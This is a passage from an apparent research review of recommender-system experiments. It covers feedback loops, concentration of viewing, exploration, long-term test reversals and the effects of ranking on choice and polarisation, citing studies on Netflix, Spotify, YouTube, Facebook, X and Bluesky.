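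Several results support this. The mix of recommendations changed during the campaign and stayed different for the next eight weeks. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in the feeds of celebrity fans tended to gain the most. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking does not control, didn't change. A mere novelty effect should have faded quickly and stayed close to the reminders.

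But the change in the mix does not fit the explanation perfectly:

| Category | Change in share of recommendations, campaign week | Change over the next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Games | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Anime and comics | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Current affairs and news | −1.8% | −1.3% |
| Books | −2.4% | −2.4% |

These are changes relative to each category's usual share, so games went from about 3.9% of recommendations to 4.1%. If the system had revealed a hidden demand for celebrities, celebrity videos should have had one of the largest gains. Games gained almost seven times as much in the later weeks.

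A simpler possibility is that a friendly celebrity kept people watching a little longer at 2 a.m., and staying up became a habit. The system takes the time of day into account, so extra viewing at night could change the mix of videos it recommends even if it learned nothing new about anyone. This is unlikely to explain the whole change, because late-night use was only 4–7% higher after the campaign. That could raise the share of games by 3.9% only if people saw nearly all their gaming videos at night. The recommender probably adapted, but it may have learned from the extra late-night sessions rather than from responses to celebrities. Comparing the two groups' daytime feeds would help separate these explanations.

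Luo and colleagues also considered whether the reminders worked as advertising. People became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category, and the increase had no clear connection with celebrities, which is evidence against the reminders advertising celebrity videos in particular. The researchers can't rule out that the reminders made people fonder of the app as a whole, but live-stream viewing didn't change, which makes this less likely.

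The researchers predicted that the system would learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, since it could already predict the preferences of fans and uninterested users. The estimated share of celebrity videos rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two groups just below the heaviest viewers and hardly changed among the heaviest viewers. This fits the prediction but supports it only weakly, because the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

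The reminders may have worked for some people. Among users who had not been on the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the campaign group, though this difference could easily be due to chance. For everyone else, the extra viewing does not show that the feed had become better. Luo and colleagues describe the change as an improved match between users and videos, but they measured how much people used the app, not whether they were glad to have stayed up.

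### Does viewing become more concentrated?

Viewing can become more varied for each person while becoming more concentrated across a platform. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues give the example of four people who each consume a different item. If a recommender leads all four to consume the same two of those items, each person has more variety than before, but the group has less.

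The largest recent experiment found that better recommendations made viewing less concentrated across the platform. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied a 60-day holdout experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received every improvement Netflix launched during the test. None of the improvements aimed to promote less popular titles.

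The researchers divided titles into superstars (the most-played 5%), the middle tail (the next 45%), and the long tail (the least-played half). The improvements moved both recommendations and viewing from superstars to the middle tail, while the long tail hardly changed.

They measured concentration by squaring each title's share of the total and adding up the squares. The result is 0.1 if ten titles have 10% each, and 0.325 if one has 55% and the other nine have 5% each. Concentration fell by 5.7% in recommendations and 1.2% in plays. The smaller fall in plays makes sense, because people can search for a hit that the home page no longer promotes.

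Aridor and colleagues attribute the result to how much data each title has. When a recommender can't predict who would like a less popular title, it tends to recommend a hit instead. Better software can learn more from the same amount of data. Middle-tail titles have the most to gain from this, because hits already reach their audiences and long-tail titles still have too little data and too few potential fans.

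People also spent 0.37% more time watching, played 1.2% more distinct titles, and watched on 0.21% more days. The titles they played were about as good a match as before, judged by how long they watched and whether they gave a thumbs-up. This suggests that Netflix was not simply adding variety for its own sake.

The experiment is good evidence that improving a mature recommender doesn't necessarily concentrate viewing. But it compares a newer recommender with a slightly older one, so it can't show whether either concentrates viewing more than having no recommender would. It also provides little evidence about the loop in which popular titles are recommended more and become more popular as a result. Both groups chose from the same catalog at the same time, so both versions of the software presumably registered the same titles as popular. All the researchers worked at Netflix, and its selected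 catalog is very different from that of a site where anyone can upload a video.

In an experiment in April and May 2019, Spotify showed a row of ten podcasts on the home pages of 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast on the service. For one group, a model chose the podcasts based on each user's music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among users of the same age group, gender and country. The personal recommendations led to 28.9% more podcast plays per user than the popular ones.

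They also made each listener's choices narrower. Holtz and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy:

variety = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

where each s is the share of a person's listening that goes to one category, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who divides their listening equally between two categories scores 0.69, and someone with a 90–10 split scores 0.33. Average variety was 11.5% lower among listeners who got personal recommendations. Because these recommendations also attracted new listeners, the researchers separately estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found a fall of 11.3%. Meanwhile, listeners became 6% more different from one another by the researchers' measure.

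This broadly fits the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, even though their recommenders made people too similar compared with an ideal recommender. The popularity list increased similarity the most, so replacing such a list with personal recommendations should make people less alike. Results from other settings differ. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar in which a recommender left each person's variety unchanged or increased it, while reducing variety overall. The two experiments used different algorithms and measures, and Lee and Hosanagar counted sales of products rather than types of podcast.

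Spotify did not update either set of recommendations during the test, so the experiment shows the effect of personalisation without a feedback loop. The effects of personalisation shrank quickly or disappeared once the test ended, while the effect of the sleep reminders on late-night use lasted at least eight weeks. This difference fits the idea that lasting effects depend on the system learning from people's responses. The evidence is only suggestive, because podcasts are very different from short videos and the number of podcasts on Spotify's home page varied a lot in the months after the test.

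### Exploration and its cost

The usual remedy for missing data is exploration, which means showing some items to learn about them. The simplest method is to pick items at random a small share of the time. If the platform in the opening example gave B 10 of the next 100 views, B's estimate would rise from 25% to about 43% on average. With 40 extra views, it would reach about 48%.

Random choice wastes views on items whose like rates are already well measured, so other methods favour items whose rates are uncertain. Thompson sampling estimates a range of plausible values for each item's true like rate, draws one value at random from each range, and shows the item with the highest draw. If A had three likes from four views and B had one from four, it would show B about 10% of the time. If many more views then established that A's true rate was 50%, B's chance would rise to about 19%, because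 B's one like in four views is compatible with a true rate above 50%.

Another method, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty. In the version that Jiang and colleagues tested, the score is:

score = average response + √(2 ln(1 + t ln² t) / n)

where t is the number of showings so far and n is the number for this item. Suppose A gets four more views and two more likes. Its score is 0.625 + 1.04 = 1.66, while B's is 0.25 + 1.47 = 1.72, so the system shows B. The bonus shrinks as an item gets more views, so an item that people really do dislike eventually stops getting many.

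When a recommender explores by showing some items at random, people see more items they don't like. If the system's best choice would satisfy 60% of viewers and a random item would satisfy 20%, choosing at random 5% of the time reduces satisfaction from 60% to 58%. This loss is immediate and easy to measure in a two-week test, whereas much of the benefit comes later and goes to other users. A company that judges changes by short tests will therefore tend to explore too little.

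A large platform can show new videos at random using only a small share of its total showings. The app in the sleep-reminder experiment has more than 400 million daily users and serves each about 400 videos a day, or around 160 billion showings in total. Giving a million new videos 100 showings each would use less than 0.1% of them. A small platform has far fewer showings to spare. Any platform would also need to screen the videos first, because random exposure would otherwise promote harmful ones too.

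Random exposure also lets the platform apply propensity weighting without guessing the probability that it showed each item, because it already knows that probability. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting could both make users' choices less alike and increase their enjoyment. They also recommend that platforms at least record what the recommender was doing when users made each choice. Weighting can't help an item that had no chance of appearing, so some exploration is still necessary. Better software can reduce the amount of exploration needed, since the Netflix improvements brought audiences to middle-tail titles without deliberate promotion.

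The obvious way to keep displayed scores from influencing ratings is to hide the score until the person has rated the item. Someone who has already finished a film loses little by this, but a shopper who is still choosing a product may want to see its score.

Exploration is a less reliable remedy if tastes change. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, adding a little randomness to the recommender with perfect knowledge made interests run away faster, because it found items that reinforced interest more strongly. Larger amounts of randomness slowed this. A steady supply of new items helped more. When five new items arrived at every step, both recommenders that explored stopped interests from running away, because they spread their recommendations over more items. The one with perfect knowledge did not, because it kept returning to the items it ranked highest. A platform could instead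 limit how often it shows each person the same kind of item.

The sleep reminders illustrate the same risk outside a simulation. If Luo and colleagues are right, the campaign worked as exploration, and what the system learned from it kept people up later. Exploration gives a recommender better information about what people will watch, but whether that information benefits them still depends on what the ranking score rewards.

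## Does ranking by quality raise or lower use over time?

People use a feed less when the platform stops ranking it. In 2020, researchers working with Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Over the next three months, these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a larger fall on an Indian platform that replaced the ranked feed with randomly drawn posts. Among active users who read posts in Hindi, time spent fell by 35% over a month, or about five minutes a day.

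Twitter ran the longest test, described in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021). From June 2016, the company kept a random 1% of accounts on a chronological feed and compared them with a random 4% whose feeds it ranked. It assigned new accounts at creation, and each account stayed in its group for life. People in the ranked group could temporarily switch ranking off but still counted as part of that group, so the gap of about 38% in posts seen per day probably understates the effect of ranking.

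In most of these tests, the ranked feed was the platform's full production system, which already included quality filters and variety rules as well as predicted engagement. The results therefore don't show how much of the extra use came from the engagement predictions alone. They do show that platforms lose a lot of use when they give up ranking, which is one reason they tend to add quality scores to an engagement ranking instead of replacing it.

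Ranking by quality can reduce use if low-quality posts attract more engagement. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts get more engagement, on average, the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules, even when people say afterwards that they disliked them. YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging than others on average. Most of the experts Cunningham and colleagues consulted thought that many quality scores reduce engagement at first but increase retention in the long run.

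### Losses that turned into gains

The evidence for that view comes mainly from five cases:

| Change | Early result | Later result | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to its ranking (2012) | Views fell 20% at once | Retention rose, by an unstated amount | Fall: YouTube. Rise: Cunningham and colleagues |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos (2015) | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up 0.5% after about two and a half months | Loss: a book quoting a YouTube manager. Gain: YouTube |
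| Facebook removes some quality scores from the ranking for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Less activity after two years, by an unstated amount | Early: a leaked document. Later: a journalist's book |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year | A post by Meta's analysts |
| Bing deliberately worsens its search results | People put more effort into rewording searches | People came back less often | A 2013 research paper |

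YouTube's 20% fall in views doesn't mean that people used the site less. Someone looking for tennis highlights might click on four misleading videos before finding the right one, which makes five views. If YouTube recommends the right video first, there is only one view, and the person may watch for longer. Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the change, said in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* that views are not a good measure "if you think about the user". A team at Bing that counted searches could have made the opposite mistake and taken worse results for an improvement.

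The tabloid case is better evidence, because the same measure fell and then rose. However, John Doerr reports the early loss in his book on business goals, quoting Goodrow, while YouTube's own account mentions only the gain. Neither figure has a published margin of error.

At Facebook, most of the effect came from removing two scores, one for clickbait and one for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. The early figure comes from a 2019 internal document, and the later result from Jeff Horwitz's 2023 book about the company. Facebook probably kept changing its ranking during those two years, so the two groups may have differed in other ways by the end.

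Notifications involve a similar trade-off to feeds, since each one may bring someone back today but make the next one easier to ignore. Instagram used to choose notifications by how likely people were to tap them, which favours people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) says that Instagram began using a newer model to target notifications that would make the most difference to whether someone visited, and that it sent substantially fewer without a decline in engagement.

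### How rare are reversals?

Five cases are a tiny share of what platforms test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users typically run 10,000 to 100,000 experiments a year, or more. Most of the experts thought that effects seldom reverse direction between a short test and the long run, and that published work exaggerates how often this happens because reversals make interesting stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction.

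The experts did name a few exceptions, including changes to content quality or relevance. Reversals can be rare overall and still common among changes of this kind. If 100 of a company's 10,000 tests concern quality, and 30 of those are the only tests that reverse, the reversal rate is 30% among quality tests but only 0.3% overall. Nobody has published such a count. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic evidence is scarce, and they take their YouTube tabloid and Facebook quality-score examples from the earlier workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two papers do not confirm each other. Companies also have little reason to publicise a quality change that lost users for good.

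Netflix has published the most systematic comparison of short-term and long-term test results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) re-examined 200 tests of Netflix's recommender, covering 1,098 variants. It compared the launch decisions Netflix would have made after measuring effects for 63 days with those it would have made from a forecast that used only the first 14 days. The forecast was a weighted sum of each user's daily results, with weights learned from other data. The two sets of decisions agreed about 95% of the time.

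The forecast found 65% of the variants that deserved a launch on the 63-day results, and 79% of the variants it selected were correct. Together, these figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 variants:

| | Forecast: launch | Forecast: don't launch |
|---|---|---|
| 63-day result: launch | 62 | 34 |
| 63-day result: don't launch | 17 | 887 |

The forecast's 95% agreement with the 63-day decisions is less impressive than it sounds, because a company that never launched anything would have agreed about 90% of the time. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, so some agreement was built in. More reassuringly, none of the variants the forecast would have launched was significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues favour shorter tests because Netflix could run up to four times as many and would need only about 53% more to make the same gains.

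Their results are weaker evidence about quality ranking. The tests changed personalisation on a service with a selected catalogue, where clickbait is much less of a problem than on Facebook. They also lasted only two months, and Facebook's reversal could have taken much longer.

Some quality changes may have no noticeable effect on use. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after someone had reported them, which reduced views of such comments by 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as they appeared and hid those above a threshold. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither the first trial, over 30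 days, nor the second, over 60 days, found a significant change in how often people visited or how much they viewed.

Before Nextdoor's first trial, reported comments made up less than 1% of the comments people saw, so hiding them left most of the site unchanged. The trials could also have missed effects as small as YouTube's gain and loss, which were both 0.5%. The smallest change they could reliably detect was 0.02 standard deviations, or about 3% of the average number of visits in the first trial. Nextdoor's results are good evidence that it could hide offensive posts without losing many visits, but they don't contradict YouTube's.

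### Why a two-week test can mislead

People often take longer than a two-week test to change their habits. Someone who sees more clickbait may click more today and only gradually come to expect less from the site. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size exponentially, then:

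share of the final effect on day t = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

That gives 15% after a week, 28% after two weeks, 50% after a month and 88% after three months. A small effect is also harder to distinguish from chance. The number of users a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so detecting the 28% present after two weeks takes about 13 times as many users as detecting the full effect.

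A slow effect can reverse the result if it works against a fast one. Suppose that demoting tabloid videos costs YouTube 1.4% of watch time at once, because people lose something they would have clicked on, and that a benefit of 2.3% builds up with a half-life of 30 days:

change on day t = −1.4 + 2.3 × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

| Day | 0 | 14 | 21 | 40 | 75 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in watch time | −1.4% | −0.8% | −0.5% | 0 | +0.5% | +0.9% |

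The numbers in this example match YouTube's results at three weeks and two and a half months, but other curves would fit those two points equally well. A team that decided after two weeks would have cancelled the change.

Effects can also shrink over time, because people often try something new and then lose interest. This is called a novelty effect. When Pinterest tested badges, the small counts on an app's icon, the number of daily users at first rose by 7%, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. Experts at the workshop agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of every test, which removes some of the novelty effect but doesn't reveal benefits that take months to appear. For instance, when YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, the rise in daily viewers kept growing during a test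 of more than four months.

User turnover is a separate problem, because a service's future audience depends on who joins and who leaves. Suppose 1,000 loyal and 1,000 casual users join a service every month, and that 5% of loyal users and 50% of casual users leave. The service settles at 20,000 loyal users and 2,000 casual ones. A new ranking then pleases casual users, so only 35% of them leave each month, but it slightly annoys loyal users, of whom 6% now leave:

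| Months after the change | Loyal users | Casual users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 19,800 | 2,300 | 22,100 |
| 4 | 19,269 | 2,704 | 21,973 |
| 12 | 18,253 | 2,852 | 21,105 |
| Eventually | 16,667 | 2,857 | 19,524 |

The total rises at first because casual users respond quickly, but it falls below its starting point in the fourth month. The service eventually loses 11% of its users, although nobody's habits change after the first month.

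Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, proves that this can happen in a similar model. In one simulation, the number of users stayed above its starting level until the seventh period. If a period is a month, even a six-month test would have looked successful. The result holds only if the service improves a lot for the people it serves badly and gets slightly worse for the people it serves well. Ma studied this only in theory, so it is unclear how often real platforms meet these conditions. Twitter's long test could have detected such a decline because it included people who joined after the test began.

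Turnover among users can make a harmful quality change look good. If a demotion pleases occasional visitors but mildly annoys a site's most loyal users, use could rise at first and later fall below where it started. A beneficial change can also look bad at first because habits change slowly.

### Short-run substitutes

Platforms can't wait a year before every decision, so they look for something they can measure in a week or two that predicts long-run use. The simplest predictor is the early value of the same measure, such as using daily users in the first week to predict daily users six months later. Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate predictions often do no better. Managers also tend to distrust a complicated formula when nobody can explain why its result changed.

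Differences between users can easily bias predictions based on past records. For example, people with a lot of free time both comment more and come back more. Pandora, a music service, ran a 21-month experiment that varied how many advertisements listeners heard. When researchers used ordinary records instead to estimate the long-term effects, their results were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

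Learning from past experiments avoids that problem but introduces another. If one group happens to have more enthusiastic users, its early clicks and later visits will both be high. Clicks would then seem to predict visits even across many tests of changes that did nothing. A platform can correct for this by randomly splitting the users in each test and comparing the clicks of one half with the visits of the other. The change has the same true effect on both halves, but the chance differences in one are independent of those in the other.

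A substitute measure can also become less reliable when teams try to raise it directly. Suppose visits on day 7 have predicted visits on day 60. A team that notifies everyone every seventh day will raise day-7 visits without necessarily affecting day-60 visits. Cunningham and colleagues found broad agreement that actions requiring more effort predict retention better, so a long comment, a bookmark or a follow should count for more than a quick like. But the workshop's experts generally thought a substitute works well only for changes similar to those it was learned from. One learned from ordinary ranking tests could easily fail on a change to quality, where the experts thought reversals were more likely.

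Netflix checks a new substitute by estimating how well it would have guided past launch decisions. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, applied several launch rules to 123 past tests and estimated how much each rule would have added to the company's main long-run measure. For example, one rule launched the variant with the largest significant gain on the old substitute, and another did the same with a new one. The new substitute did better, and Netflix adopted it. With this method, a company can judge a measure by the decisions it leads to, which is what the company most needs to know. But the method is limited by the past tests available, and companies tend to stop tests early when the results look bad. They therefore have few long records of changes that began with a loss, as YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos did.

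### Coming back and being better off

People may return to a platform out of habit or for a tiny benefit, so even a perfect forecast of retention would not show whether using it does them much good. In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) cite research linking heavy social media use among adolescents to lost sleep, though they say it needs more study before anyone can attribute this to engagement ranking. A fall in use could therefore be good for some users. The people who spent 20% less time on Facebook in 2020 were not necessarily worse off, and a quality-based ranking change that permanently reduced late-night scrolling might be worth making even though it would fail a retention test.

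Platform changes have had little effect on direct measures of benefit. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts it expected to lead to conversations between friends and relatives. In one test, the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months. When Instagram hid like counts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but well-being again did not change. Ranking could still affect well-being in ways these experiments miss, such as by changing what publishers produce. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that narrow aims work better, and gave the example of reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers.

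Moehring and colleagues propose legally requiring platforms to run holdout experiments of at least 12 months, publish the combined results, and let independent auditors check them. They also want platforms to disclose how they measure long-term value to users and how they judge the teams that design the ranking. Year-long tests would have detected the reversals YouTube reported, and publishing the results would reveal failed quality changes as well as successful ones. The choice of measures matters as much as the length of the test. If a platform reported only visits, a person who came back every night and regretted it would count as a success, so platforms would also need to ask people in both groups whether they were glad they had spent the time.

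## Does ranking change what people choose, or only what they are shown?

If a platform promotes news, people will usually watch more of it, even if their interest in news has not grown. Suppose a feed shows someone 100 videos a week, five of them news, and the person watches one in ten videos of any kind. If the platform raises the number of news videos to 20, that person will watch four times as much news while still choosing only one in ten of the news videos shown.

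Experiments on ranking can measure three outcomes: exposure (what the system shows people), choice (what they pick from it), and what they choose after the ranking returns to normal. The last is usually the closest researchers get to measuring a change in taste.

### How far exposure can move

Platforms can change exposure a lot. After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, it reported that US watch time of those videos from recommendations to non-subscribers had fallen by 70%. The figure excludes views from searches, subscriptions and links on other sites. If those recommendations had supplied 40% of all borderline viewing, for example, the total would have fallen by 28%, or by less if some viewers searched out the videos. By 2021, borderline videos were getting most of their views from the other sources. YouTube did not explain how it measured the fall. If it counted only videos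 its classifier had labelled, the figure also excludes any the classifier missed.

Views of misinformation on Facebook fell 12% after the company added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts. This, too, is mainly a change in what people were shown. Neither company reported whether people became less inclined to watch or read such material when they came across it.

William Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for it, one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the 2026 study. Compared with a chronological feed, a feed ranked by predicted engagement showed users about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80%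 more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly.

The third feed demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters, and favoured constructive posts. It showed users less outrage than the engagement feed did, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to other networks.

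### Choosing from what is on offer

A recommendation can lead someone to choose an item by reminding them that it exists or by giving them a reason to think they would like it. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated the two effects on MovieLens, which recommends films but does not stream them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films that the system ranked highest and randomly divided them into three groups. For six months, the site recommended films only from the first group. Surveys asked users what they expected of films from the first and second groups, so users were reminded of films in the second group without being recommended them. Films in the third group were neither recommended nor included in the surveys.

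| | Chance that the user watched the film | Chance that the user opened its details page |
|---|---|---|
| Neither survey nor recommendation | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Survey only | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Recommendation | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The three groups of films suited each user equally well, so the recommendations must have caused the increase. Bringing a film to mind accounted for only a small part of the increase, although users may also notice a film more often on a recommendation list than in an occasional survey. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction.

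Watching a film also changed what people expected of similar films. Someone who enjoys their first Korean thriller may choose another a month later because they have discovered a taste they already had. A lasting change in people's choices can therefore come from learning, even if their tastes stay the same.

With news, the mix that people click on tends to follow the mix they see. Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, ran a five-week trial with 120 American readers of a daily newsletter of Associated Press stories. One group's newsletter matched only the topics each reader usually clicked on. The other two groups' newsletters also matched the agency's balance of domestic and world news that day. The researchers measured how far each reader's clicks departed from the agency's balance:

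divergence = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

Here each p is a category's share of the agency's stories, and each q is its share of the reader's clicks. The balanced newsletters reduced the divergence by about 93%, but that percentage exaggerates the change in what readers clicked. If the agency published equal amounts of domestic and world news, a fall from the first group's typical divergence of 0.10 to 0.007 would mean that a reader's clicks went from a 71–29 split to a 56–44 split. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked.

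Readers who picked stories by topic alone would also produce this result, so it doesn't show that their tastes changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that balanced newsletters may also lead readers to value balance more, because agreement with a statement about the importance of balance fell by about 14% in the first group and held steady in the others. But only 28 people answered any of the surveys, so a few people changing their minds could have produced the difference.

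### Who leads whom on YouTube?

Critics have accused YouTube's recommender of leading people towards extreme politics. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested this by comparing what real people watched with what they would have watched by following recommendations alone. They took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of Americans, 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right videos and 32 from people who watched almost entirely centrist ones. For each history, four automated accounts (bots) watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four.

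One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the home page. On average, these three watched videos that were less partisan than the real person's, and the gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right material. The three bots' viewing did not become more extreme over time.

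This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing people further than they wanted to go, at least after its changes in 2019, but weaker evidence about what they would have watched without a recommender. Suppose a sidebar lists 27 moderate videos and three far-right ones. A person who always picks the far-right ones will watch only far-right videos, while a bot that picks at random will choose them 10% of the time. The average recommendation is milder than the person's choices, but the sidebar could still have supplied every far-right video they watched. Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the preferences people had when the study began.

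In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch, whether the bot had watched 30 far-right videos or 120. They lingered on the home page, and stayed there longer for the bots that had watched 120. Someone whose interests have changed may therefore keep seeing videos that match their old interests on the home page.

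### What happens when the push stops

Most experiments stop measuring when they restore the normal ranking. *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It recorded people's viewing for one week before, two weeks during and one week after an attempt to get YouTube to recommend more news. A browser extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes while the browser was open, and YouTube counted these videos as part of the person's history. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from centrist outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet. The analysis covers 1,188 people, of whom 430 had this version of the extension.

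| | Week before | During | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| News as a share of recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News as a share of videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |
| Share watched divided by share recommended | 0.57 | 1.14 | 0.46 |

In the week after the nudge ended, people still watched about 0.25 more news videos per active day than the control group, down from 1.01 more during the nudge. But YouTube was still recommending more than twice as much news as before, and relative to what it offered them, people picked news slightly less often than they had at the start. The remaining extra viewing is therefore fairly good evidence that the recommender was still acting on a history the researchers had altered, but only weak evidence that people had developed a new taste for news. The late-night sleep reminders had a similar after-effect on recommendations.

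The bottom row is a rough guide, because people also find videos through searches and links. It's also unclear why the ratio doubled during the nudge. The researchers found no significant difference in how high news appeared on the page between those weeks and afterwards. They suggest viewing fell in the final week partly because that week coincided with Christmas or New Year for most participants.

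The clearest sign of a lasting change in choice is in the political slant of what conservative participants watched. On a scale where zero is neutral and positive numbers are conservative, the news and political videos they watched averaged 0.56 before the nudge and 0.30 in the week after. The average for videos recommended to them fell less, from 0.25 to 0.16. They still chose videos further to the right than those they were offered, but the gap had narrowed. Few people in each political group were still active by the last week, so the result needs a larger test.

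Another group saw a banner about the benefits of news, with a button leading to YouTube's news section. Only 12.7% clicked the button, and the group did not watch significantly more news. These participants already agreed strongly that watching news mattered, so a reminder could hardly have strengthened that opinion much. Neither version of the extension reduced use of YouTube, and people whose histories it altered were active on 0.57 more days than the control group during the two weeks.

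### Do attitudes follow?

In that study, watching more news had no detectable effect by the end of the nudge on people's political participation, how accurately they judged true and false claims, or their hostility to the other party.

Experiments on a site built to resemble YouTube had a similar result. In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) showed people a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then let them choose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Some people got recommendations that mostly took the same side as the video they had just watched, and others got a balanced mix. Across three experiments with 7,851 people, the slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their views about policy. The published version, *Short-term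 exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), covers four experiments and about 9,000 people, according to the University of Pennsylvania. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one sitting is a weak test of whether people drift towards extremes over months.

Experiments that change how much hostility people see in their own feeds have had more success. They usually measure affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party rather than disagreement with its policies. Participants rate how warmly they feel towards each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees.

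Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 Americans who used X and supported one of the two main parties. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Everyone's feed stayed the same for three days. For the next seven, a browser extension moved posts with at least four of these features down some people's feeds and added more of them to others', while control groups kept their normal feeds.

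| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to these posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, during the week | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Warmth the day after it ended | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Anger during the week (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Reassuringly, the two treatments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts. However, the effects measured the day after the experiment are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for showing fewer hostile posts. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the experiment. Most participants also said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

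Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and infer that any effect would be small, but their figures do not rule out a sizeable one. Among people who saw fewer hostile posts, the like rate was 4.15%, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and the repost rate was 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These relative falls of 16% and 38% could be due to chance, but a platform would want a larger trial before assuming that the change does not reduce engagement.

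The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and much longer. Stray and colleagues recruited 9,386 American adults and changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months from September 2024, covering the presidential election. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking. The others each had one of five rankers, three of which the organisers chose through a competition:

| Ranker | What it did | Effect on the polarisation index, in standard deviations |
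|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the parties | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
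| Add News | Inserted news on subjects that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

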